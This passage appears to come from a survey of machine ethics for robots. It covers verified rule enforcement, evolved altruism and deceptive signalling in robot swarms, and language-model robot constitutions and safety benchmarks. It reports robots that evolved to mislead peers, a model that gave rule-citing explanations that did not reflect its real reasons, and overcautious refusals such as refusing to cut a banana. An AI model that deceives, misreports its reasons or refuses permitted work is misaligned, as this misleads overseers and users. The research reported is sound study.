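Model checking can also compare a robot's design with its rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers have accidentally given priority to finishing the current task. The checker returns a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot abandons the errand only after three minutes and calls for help only after five. This run shows the engineers which part of the design to change.

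### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a program that applies SLEEC rules during operation. Their test case is a robot in a rehabilitation centre. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

- Show the next exercise after a minute's rest,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage the patient,
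- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask the patient how to proceed,
- unless the exercise has caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

A later exception overrides an earlier one. If a patient did too few repetitions and has already had encouragement, the robot asks what the patient would like to do. If the patient is also in pain, it calls the nurse instead.

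The rule is less clear about a patient in pain who has not yet been encouraged. If the last exception that applies always takes priority, the robot calls the nurse at once. De Sanctis and colleagues instead say that the check for physical problems takes effect only after encouragement, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. On their reading, the robot would first encourage a patient who stops because of moderate pain. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with explicit if-then-else statements because the word is ambiguous in logic. Whoever writes the rule would then have to state which of the two readings they mean.

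De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the program produced the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a conversation or an exercise session. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but real rule sets are small. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, though without the time limits.

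The expected responses in the 750 tests came from the same nine rules, and the test program supplied the conditions directly. The perfect score therefore shows only that the program follows its rules when it has the right facts. The tests didn't check whether a robot could tell pain from tiredness. Four experts reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, but the team accepts that the rules may still be incomplete or wrong.

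### Correct reasoning from a wrong rule

The proofs about the Nao have the same limit. If its map marked B as dangerous instead of A, the robot would guard B while the proxy human walked to A, and all three of Asimov's properties would still hold. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing. They claim only that its actions are "taken for the right reasons", meaning that each choice follows from the robot's beliefs and its code of ethics.

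The code can be wrong as well. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire at night. Its program, a new version of HERA, used the doctrine of double effect. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of -1, because lights use electricity. Switching on the lights and evacuating therefore did much more good than harm, with a total value of $10 - 1 = 9$.

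But the doctrine's ban on bad means still applied. People needed the lights on to see their way out. Because the lights had a negative value, the program classed them as a bad means and ruled out the evacuation. It would have allowed the evacuation in daylight.

The program applied the doctrine correctly, and a proof that it did would have succeeded. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval from the people affected by a set of rules is not enough, because many of them would miss a consequence like this one. The designers could not agree on a solution at first, but now lean towards giving the negative value to the electricity used, a side effect of having the lights on, instead of to the lights themselves.

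Dennis and Fisher recommend checking whether the program follows its ethical theory, as the proofs about Asimov's laws did. They also recommend checking whether the theory gives acceptable answers in particular scenarios, for instance whether the house always evacuates people from a fire, by day or by night. In earlier work, they and other colleagues checked that an uncrewed aircraft forced to make an emergency landing would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

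Model checking can try every combination of conditions within a scenario, so it could catch a fault that appears only after dark. Someone still has to think of the scenario and know what the robot should do. The right action is easy to identify when a house is on fire, but harder when a person on the floor says she doesn't want an ambulance.

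## Altruism found by selection and search in simulated populations

Headleand wired his altruists by hand, and the builders of the Nao programmed its priorities. With artificial selection, the experimenter decides only how robots earn points and which controllers get copied. Nobody instructs a robot to help, so if helping spreads, something must have benefited from it.

### How a controller evolves

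The method is called evolutionary robotics. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots with a small neural network, a set of simple units that turn sensor readings into motor speeds. If $x_i$ are the inputs to a unit and $w_i$ the strengths of its connections, a typical unit's output is

$$o = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

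A string of numbers, the genome, stores the connection strengths. Evolution then runs in a cycle:

1. The program gives every robot in the first generation a random genome, so the robots drive around aimlessly.
2. Each robot spends some time in the test world, and a formula turns its performance into a fitness score.
3. The program picks genomes for the next generation, favouring those with high scores.
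4. It copies them, sometimes swaps pieces between two of them, and changes a few bits at random.
5. The new genomes control the next generation, and the cycle returns to step 2.

In one experiment, wheeled robots had to move efficiently through a maze. Most stopped hitting the walls within 100 generations. The best ones drove at about half their top speed, although nobody had set a speed limit. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so faster robots detected the walls too late.

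Selection can also reward robots for exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and these robots fail in the real world. Floreano and Keller ran most of their generations in simulation, then loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

In this work, an act is cooperative if it raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruistic if it raises the recipient's fitness but lowers the helper's. Both definitions are based on points, not motives. In an early test, ten robots the size of sugar cubes could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it, and a large token earned one point for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots always evolved to specialise in small tokens, which took less work for the same personal reward. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones.

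### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can spread. Helping is costly, but if those who receive the help carry the same genes, the genes for helping may still gain. A helpful behaviour becomes more common when

$$rb - c > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad r > \frac{c}{b}$$

Here $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the others, and $r$ is relatedness, which measures how much more alike the helper and the others are than random members of the population.

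Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with simulated robots. Eight robots and eight food items shared an arena half a metre across. When a robot had pushed an item to the white wall, one output of its network determined whether it kept the reward or shared it. A kept item earned the robot $c$ points. A shared item earned it nothing and gave the other seven $b$ points between them. A robot's fitness was therefore

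$$f = c \, n_{\text{kept}} + \frac{b}{7} \, n_{\text{others}}$$

where $n_{\text{others}}$ is the number of items that the other robots collected and shared. MIT Technology Review (2011) described robots sharing food to help one another through lean times, but no robot in the simulation could go hungry. Sharing only changed how the program credited the points.

The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one 4, so that $c/b$ is 0.25. Take a group with three copies of one genome, three of a second and two of a third. If a robot of the first kind shares an item, each of the others gets 4/7 of a point. Two of them are its clones, so copies of its genome gain 8/7. A robot of the third kind has only one clone, whose gain is 4/7. The average over all eight robots is

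$$\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{8}{7} + \frac{2}{8} \times \frac{4}{7} = 1$$

This equals the point that the sharer gave up, so selection should favour neither keeping nor sharing. Relatedness in this group is 0.25, so the rule gives the same result: $0.25 \times 4 - 1 = 0$. The table shows this calculation for all five kinds of group.

| Genomes in the group of eight | $r$ | $rb - c$ | What selection should favour |
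|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unrelated | 0 | -1 | Keeping |
| Three, three and two copies | 0.25 | 0 | Neither |
| Six copies and two others | 0.54 | 1.14 | Sharing |
| Seven copies and one other | 0.75 | 2 | Sharing |
| Eight copies | 1 | 3 | Sharing |

Waibel and colleagues combined these five levels of relatedness with five values of $c/b$. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. In every case, altruism became common when $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare when $r$ was lower. With the smallest ratio, 0.01, robots with any relatives in their group shared almost everything, while unrelated robots shared almost nothing.

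Relatedness had only five levels, so this pattern alone places the switch only somewhere between two neighbouring levels. The four combinations in which $r$ equalled $c/b$ give more exact evidence. In these, the share of food that robots gave away did not differ significantly from its starting value of one half, and it varied far more between populations than in the other combinations, as expected if only chance was changing it.

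Hamilton's rule held even though the robots violated the assumption in its derivation that genes have small and separate effects. In two of the evolved treatments, a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than 25% in over two-fifths of robots, and its effect depended on another gene in almost three-fifths of them. But the experimenters fixed the value of every food item regardless of what the other robots did, so the experiment left out cases where the benefit of helping depends on who else helps, as it often does in nature.

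The result's contribution to biology is debatable. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* treats it as a quantitative confirmation of the rule. However, *The inclusive fitness controversy* argues that the most general form of the rule covers every case of natural selection, which leaves room for debate about what it explains. A rule that general could hardly have failed the test, unlike the version with fixed costs and simple relatedness, which is also the one a robot designer can use.

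A designer can set the relatedness $r$ by choosing which robots run the same program. If all of them do, $r$ is 1 and helping should evolve whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. In *Robots learn to share, validating Hamilton's rule (w/ video)* (2011), Floreano said that his group was already using the method to improve the control of flying swarms. Relatedness also mattered in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, where robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help, while robots with unrelated partners helped less often than expected by chance.

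### Robots that inform and mislead

The Lausanne group also let robots evolve signals. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light visible to the others. Producing the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight robots fitted around it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

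The researchers varied relatedness and the unit of selection, breeding either from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best colonies. For comparison, they also evolved colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| | Breeding from the best robots | Breeding from the best colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Helpful signals, more food than without lights | Helpful signals, more food than without lights |
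| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals, less food than without lights | Helpful signals, more food than without lights |

Helpful signals took two forms. Among clones bred from the best colonies, robots in 12 of 20 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. Robots in the other eight lit up near the poison, and in nearly all of those populations they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, yet none of the poison-signalling populations switched in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the rest kept their old response would only have confused them. Selection can therefore leave a group with a less effective convention even when all its members have the same interests.

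Among unrelated robots competing as individuals, the light came on mostly far from the food. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced how this behaviour evolved in a similar population. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so blue light was most concentrated there and robots that approached it did well. The food then became crowded, which favoured robots that stayed dark while feeding. After 52 generations, the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

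The robots never hid the food completely. At the end, 61.5% never lit up beside it, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less. A robot that revealed the food therefore lost little, so the pressure to conceal it weakened before concealment was complete.

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller later tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably blue light showed where the food was. Unrelated robots found less food than robots made blind to blue light, so being able to communicate left them worse off.

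Vanderelst and Winfield had to change a line of the robot Walter's program to make it mislead a player. The Lausanne robots evolved to mislead one another, although their score did not reward harm. Clones and unrelated robots evolved opposite behaviour under the same scoring formula, so someone who knew only the formula, and not who was competing with whom, could not have predicted which robots would be honest. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* offers engineers a similar lesson, that a swarm performs better when each robot's interest is closer to the group's.

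### Rule sets that evolve

A list of connection strengths means little to a reader. Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, evolved rules that a person can read. Their agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each has five to seven rules that link a condition to an action. One possible condition is that the closest agent is less than 10 rounds old and the agent's own health is below 20. There are four actions:

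- **Forage:** collect up to 20 units of health from a cell with food.
- **Steal:** take 25 units from another agent.
- **Share:** give another agent a quarter of one's own health.
- **Wander:** move at random.

Every agent loses 10 units a round and dies when it has none left or reaches 100 rounds of age. Healthy adults that meet can have a child, whose rules are a random mixture of theirs with occasional mutations. This world needs no fitness formula, because agents that stay healthy longer have more children.

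Spronck and Berendsen class stealing as destructive egoism and sharing as true altruism. They count a society as ethical if it avoids destructive egoism, and they especially wanted to see whether some altruism would evolve. They compared four agent designs. The minimal agents had only the features described above. Agents with families could recognise their children, agents with memory knew who had helped or robbed them, and agents with reputations were known to everyone as friendly, hostile or neutral.

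The table shows what adults did in the last quarter of each run, as an average over 20 societies. Wandering makes up the rest.

| Design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Family, with a parental instinct | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Family, with no instinct and no stealing | 82.1% | Impossible | 15.5% |
| Memory | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation, running balance | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
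| Reputation, friendly forever | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Reputation, hostile forever | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The minimal agents behave as they do because stealing brings in more than foraging and has no penalty, while sharing brings nothing back. Extra food in the world led to more theft.

In the family design, children were so weak that they generally needed food from their parents. All of the first 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Spronck and Berendsen then added an instinct that made parents feed their children whenever no rule applied. These societies survived, but hardly any sharing evolved in the rules because the instinct made it unnecessary. Finally, they removed the instinct and the option to steal, and started with an agent in every cell. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and in those the parents had rules for feeding their children.

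Hamilton's rule offers an explanation. A child gets about half its rules from each parent, so a parent with a rule for feeding children often feeds a child that carries the same rule. But the 15.5% is weak evidence that altruism tends to evolve, because the designers had abolished theft and a society whose parents did not share had little chance of being among the 20 survivors.

Memory made little difference to sharing, probably because agents lived short lives and seldom met the same neighbour again. The effect of reputation depended on how agents earned it. Under "friendly forever", an agent that shared once was marked friendly until it died, and some agents evolved rules for sharing with friendly or neutral neighbours. But an agent could also share once, steal for the rest of its life and still be marked friendly. Under "hostile forever", a single theft marked an agent as hostile for life.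 Agents evolved rules for robbing known thieves, and theft was lower than in any other design that allowed it.

Spronck and Berendsen conclude that a more altruistic moral sense evolved in two cases, the families without theft and the "friendly forever" societies. The "friendly forever" societies are a poor example of ethical behaviour by the researchers' own definition, because more than a third of all actions were thefts. The "hostile forever" societies did better if protecting others from harm matters more than generosity, though they showed almost no altruism.

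### Trade-offs in a swarm that moves birds

Robots can also search for actions that are acceptable under several ethical views. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (preprint, September 2026) applies this idea to a simulated swarm of drones that keeps birds off Sydney airport's runways. Each drone compares the directions it could fly, and nothing in the system evolves. The designers run many scenarios to find out where their values conflict.

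The drones herd the birds like sheepdogs. If a drone comes too close, the birds panic and may injure themselves, and if it stays too far away, they ignore it. A consequentialist might accept some stress in order to move the birds quickly, while a duty not to distress animals might forbid that. A drone that valued fairness might stay back because the others had done less of the work, even if the mission's leader ordered it forward.

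A drone gives each direction a penalty for each of ten concerns, including crashes, injuries, pressure on the birds, formation and fair use of battery power. It can then take the direction with the lowest penalty. Adding up the penalties is risky, according to the preprint, because enough small breaks in formation could then outweigh a crash.

The preprint offers two alternative ways to weigh a pair of concerns, such as injury and keeping the flock of drones together. Its injury penalties run from 121 to 130 and its flocking penalties from 41 to 70. The first method divides the flocking penalty by the injury penalty and sets a point of indifference, for example at 0.4. With a flocking penalty of 45 and an injury penalty of 121, the ratio is 0.37 and only injury counts. With penalties of 60 and 121, the ratio is 0.50, so flocking also gets some weight. However, the ratio doesn't show how severe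 the penalties are overall. Penalties of 52 and 130 give 0.4, and so do 48.4 and 121, although the first pair is worse in both respects.

The second method writes both penalties as binary numbers and interleaves their digits to form a single code. If injury is 10 and flocking is 01, the code is 1001, or 9 in decimal. The designer then draws a curve that assigns a penalty to every code. Unlike a sum, the code preserves both values, so the designer can treat one injury in a scattered flock differently from many injuries in a tidy one.

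With either method, people must decide how bad it is to injure a bird before the program can find the best direction. The preprint acknowledges this and states that optimisation must not replace moral judgement. It presents a design and a simulator but no trials, so there is no evidence yet that such drones would clear a runway or spare the birds.

### Moral behaviour or only cooperation

In *Simulation as a Method of Ethics*, Cardoso and Pereira argue that we can learn about morality from simple simulated agents. They describe populations that play repeated games in which some agents recognise intentions, make commitments and accept apologies. The strategies that become stable correspond to norms, which Cardoso and Pereira think ethics can usefully study at this simple level. Spronck and Berendsen add that human morals may also have evolved. If they did, anyone who discounts the robots'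 helpfulness because it came from selection must discount people's helpfulness too.

The behaviour of a single robot gives this view some support. Waibel's robots could not tell clones from outsiders, so in a group of seven clones and one outsider, a robot that shared gave the outsider as much as it gave each clone. Sharing lost the robot a point and brought it nothing in return. Its genome benefited only through its copies in the other clones.

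The opposite answer is that the robots merely cooperate, in the everyday sense of the word. The bird preprint draws on the philosopher S. F. Sapontzis to argue that a wolf caring for its young can act morally, because it recognises their need and could do otherwise. An ant following a scent trail is not a moral agent, because it does not grasp what makes the act good. The sharing robots are much closer to the ant, since their sensors detected food, walls and other robots, but not whether another robot was short of points. In Moor's terms they are implicit ethical agents at most. The same kind of selection that produced sharing in some robots also produced misleading behaviour in others.

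Judging by these experiments, the second answer describes the robots better. This doesn't make their help less useful, but it does affect how long the help will last. A robot with a fixed genome keeps sharing even when sharing is no longer advantageous. But if an engineer moved evolved altruists into groups of unrelated robots and restarted selection, Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing would decline over the generations, even if the score stayed the same.

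## Rules written in plain language for robots run by language models

A designer can write the rules for a robot run by a language model as ordinary sentences, and the model applies them when it chooses the robot's tasks. The designer can also edit these sentences directly, which isn't possible with Waibel's evolved robots because they have only connection strengths and no written rule for sharing food.

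In Arkin's governor, a programmer writes each prohibition as a function $f(E)$ of the evidence. With a language model, nobody writes $f$. The robot's software puts the rules $R$, a description of the scene $x$ and a proposed task $t$ into one text, called a prompt, and the model $M$ returns a verdict:

$$\text{verdict} = M(R, x, t)$$

A plain-language ban on sharp objects can cover scissors without defining "sharp", because the model learned during training how people use the word. But the same ban may have different effects with a different model.

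### AutoRT's constitution

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around offices and kitchens to collect training data. They believe it was the first in which robots controlled by language models set their own goals in the real world and acted on them. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. Each attempt went through four steps:

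1. The robot drives to a place with objects in view, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the scene.
2. A language model proposes tasks, with the rules in its prompt.
3. A second prompt, containing the same rules, asks a language model to filter the list. It either rejects a task with a reason or assigns it to a human operator, a scripted picking routine or a learned controller.
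4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

Ahn and colleagues call the list of rules a robot constitution. Its first three rules are Asimov's laws with two changes. Protecting the robot's own existence now ranks above obeying orders, because people's requests were more likely to endanger the robot than the robot was to endanger people. The first law also loses its clause about allowing harm through inaction, so a robot that watched someone walk into a hole would break no rule. They say they removed the clause because the robot's agency is limited and they did not want to bias it towards inaction, but the second reason is puzzling because the clause demands action.

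The remaining rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment, lifting anything heavier than a book, or using two arms. The robot does not weigh objects first, so the model has to guess from a description whether something is heavier than a book. Under the same rule, the robot can push plastic chairs, so the model must also distinguish pushing from lifting.

Several safeguards work whatever the model decides. The robots pause if the force on a joint exceeds a limit, and a person can disconnect them with a physical button. Someone had to keep every robot in sight unless its workspace was fenced off, and staff removed dangerous objects beforehand. A force limit can stop an arm from pressing too hard, but preventing a robot from gently pouring water into a laptop depends on the rules and the model.

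### How many bad tasks the filter caught

In a sample of 64 scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks. The researchers judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible, and the filter rejected 17 of those, or 55%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 good tasks. The share of good tasks rose from 88% to 93%, although 14 of the 31 bad tasks got through. All 14 were tasks for a human operator, who refused to do them.

In a harder test, Ahn and colleagues used five scenes containing people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. They varied the prompt that proposed the tasks and the prompt that filtered them.

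| Prompt for proposing tasks | Unsuitable tasks proposed | Left after a filter without rules | Left after a filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 36 of 49 | 32 | 2 |
| Contains no rules | 41 of 50 | 29 | 6 |
| Contains the constitution | 15 of 50 | 13 | 5 |

The constitution clearly helped at both steps. As a filter, it caught 34 of the 36 bad tasks that the model had proposed on request, but only 10 of the 15 that the model had proposed despite having the rules. In the second case, it also rejected 10 of the 35 suitable tasks. The 15 bad tasks were probably less obvious, and the same rules had already failed to prevent them once, so applying the rules twice is not like having two independent checks.

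### Rules generated from pictures

People who write a short constitution can cover only the hazards they think of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules instead. They started with harmless pictures of homes and offices, taken by cameras on robots and people. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the picture to show it. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

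Another program merged thousands of such rules into a shorter list, adding a rule only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. A language model then amended the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which following a rule gave a bad result and rewriting the rule to allow for it. Asimov's first law, for example, might stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that would save a patient, so the amended law refers to minimising harm.

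Amending makes constitutions much longer. Ten rounds of amendments expanded one list of 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to 67,000, and the rules became more general and more alike. The method can also generate rules that suit only some places. One rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might be sensible in a hospital but would make most household robots useless. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before using it.

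### What the ASIMOV benchmark asks

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about what a robot or person should do. Some come with one of the altered pictures. Others come from American hospital injury reports or pose dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. In a typical question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway before the students change classes, and the model must say whether leaving without putting up warning signs is undesirable. A model with a constitution must instead say whether the instruction violates that constitution. The score is the share of answers that match the judgement of human raters.

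Sermanet and colleagues tested hundreds of constitutions with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a second mode, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. This imitates a model with corrupted values.

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
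| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended ten times | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is the 84.3% at the bottom right, an average that includes the reversed mode. In normal mode, the best generated constitution scored 2.6 points higher than Asimov's laws and 4.1 points higher than no rules. The amended "good person" rule did slightly better than that constitution with less than a hundredth of the text, and "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. With 1,140 human labels, the margin of error on each score is roughly two points, so many of these differences may be due to chance. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the short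 rules do well because the model already has good values.

Long constitutions help far more when the model's values are reversed. A model with the wrong idea of good can still answer a factual question, such as whether something lies outside a fence. But part of the improvement over no rules comes from asking a different question. Without a constitution, the model has to say whether an instruction is undesirable, and reversing its values directly affects that answer.

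On the injury questions alone, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These are small differences on 163 labelled answers, but they give no reason to assume a constitution tested with one model will work equally well with another.

### Videos, robot limits and people nearby

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented the second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. In one picture test, each of the robot's arms can lift at most 10 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may pick up.

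The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best score for predicting how an action would change the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. In the picture test, models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

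The model also had to name the last moment in each video at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. That measure counts an answer up to half a second after the human one as correct, even though a robot that acts after the last possible moment can't prevent the injury.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate model. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the company's scores on two safety tests.

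| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was about four months old, so progress was very fast. Although it was a specialised robotics model, it did worse on both tests than the two general models. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. Even so, a 93% score means about one wrong answer in fourteen, and failing to detect a person is much worse than stopping needlessly.

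*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. This version tests the model's decisions during a task instead of asking it questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's limits and trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close. It also has to hold back tasks that the movement model probably can't do, and ask a person when an instruction is unclear. Testing these decisions is more useful for a robot than asking whether an instruction sounds undesirable.

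### Harm that shows only in comparison

A robot can also treat people unfairly without doing anything that looks dangerous. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) examined language models that approve discriminatory, violent or unlawful robot tasks. One part measured direct discrimination in decisions such as how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. Another tested whether models correctly judge the safety of a task in context. The study follows earlier work in which a robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races.

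AutoRT's constitution has no rule about fairness, and adding one might not help much. Suppose a robot keeps two metres away from one resident and one metre away from another. Each distance is harmless, so a filter that checks one task at a time would approve both. A tester can find the problem only by repeating the task with a different description of the person and comparing the results. The original ASIMOV question would not reveal it either, because it covers only a single instruction.

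### Sentences compared with code

Rules written in plain language cover unforeseen cases far better than coded rules do. The Nao in Bremner's experiments could guard people against one marked hazard, whereas AutoRT's robots entered rooms full of objects that nobody had listed and attempted more than 6,650 different instructions. But a model can apply a written rule too broadly, while a coded rule would more likely fail by not covering a case at all. In a live test by Sermanet and colleagues, a model would not let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also ruled out cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing.

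Coded rules are more predictable than rules written in plain language. Given the same stored beliefs, the Nao's decision module always makes the same choice, and an engineer can trace that choice to a line of code. Ahn and colleagues warn that a language model may not follow its prompt. A model can generate an explanation that cites a rule for a refusal, but that rule may not be what caused the refusal.

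Rules written in code are also faster to apply. De Sanctis's program applied its rules in 76 milliseconds. Assuming four characters per token (the word fragments that a model processes), the 128-rule constitution is about 75,000 tokens long. That would fill more than half of ER 2's input limit before any of the robot's observations were added. Smaller models are faster but generally scored lower in the tests by Jindal and colleagues. AutoRT could be slow because it chose tasks before the robot moved. *VoLo* (2026) describes a more recent system that keeps the robot still when its model has to continue reasoning during a task. Standing still is usually safe for a robot at a kitchen counter, but it was the wrong choice for the robot at the hole.

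Nobody can yet prove that a language model will apply a written rule correctly in every situation, as model checking did for the Nao's small set of comparisons. Engineers can, however, prove how the code around the model will behave. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the software rejects any report that a task is finished unless the model has just made a new observation of the scene. This guarantees a recent observation, but the software still relies on the model to judge whether the task is finished. Similarly, a proof could show that the robot always stops when the model reports a person nearby, but not that the model will report every person who is nearby.

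Designers therefore combine a language model's reasoning about safety with simpler safety systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, describes adding such reasoning on top of systems for avoiding collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Combining layers helps only if they fail in different situations, as a language model and a force limit do. AutoRT's two prompts contain the same constitution, so they probably fail in many of the same situations.

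### From a right answer to a safe movement

A correct answer on the original ASIMOV benchmark shows that a model can recognise a bad instruction when someone describes the situation and asks about it. A working robot has to notice the hazard itself, remember to check, choose a better action and carry it out. The agents in *Look Before You Jump In* often failed to do this. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following do not adequately measure safe decisions. Their benchmark combines 1,092 tasks based on a single moment with 540 that unfold over time.

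A robot can carry out a good decision badly. AutoRT's learned controller completed 4.7% of the tasks it attempted, against 82% for human operators. The filter can approve "put the cup on the shelf" without predicting where the cup will land. Newer robots do better, but Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 60% when it directed a real robot's movement model and 74% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely. Anthropic tested general-purpose models on several robot bodies and found that they could not control a humanoid without a separately trained movement controller, which a test of the language model alone does not cover.

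The tests also leave out the place where the robot works. *ARC* (2026) says that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole robot system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A hospital and a warehouse could use the same model but need different permissions. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which rules out jobs like the Andersons' medication reminders.

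## How to judge whether a robot behaved ethically

The ASIMOV benchmark scores a model by how often its answers match those of human raters. Headleand counted surviving Vessels, Winfield and colleagues counted rescues, and Bremner and colleagues proved that a Nao's choices followed Asimov's laws. These methods assess different things, so a robot can do well on one and badly on another. Nallur describes how to validate ethical machines objectively as an unresolved problem. Many researchers pick a dilemma, decide how a machine should resolve it, and call the design a success if the machine does so.

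| Measure | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors or rescues | The behaviour led to a good outcome in that setting | Whether the experimenter counted the right outcome, and why the robot acted |
| Conformity to a stated rule | The program follows its rule | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Agreement with experts | The program gives the experts' answers to those cases | Whether a robot could recognise such cases for itself |
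| Observers' impressions | People see the behaviour as ethical | Whether anything in the machine corresponds to what they see |

### An egoist at the hole

Headleand objects that the experiment with the hole rewards altruism. An egoist robot with nothing to gain from a rescue would keep itself safe and let the human fall. It would fail the test even though it had followed its own ethical code. Headleand wanted a measure that worked for selfish characters as well as generous ones, because films and games need both.

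He is right that a count of rescues cannot show how faithfully a robot follows a theory. To test this, a tester has to name the theory and then choose cases where rival theories would require a different action. But faithfulness is a weak standard by itself. The aggressive Walter followed its scoring rule perfectly when it pointed the player to the wrong cup. Someone still has to judge whether the rule is ethical, and a robot's conformity to the rule doesn't show that.

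### Asking ethicists the same questions

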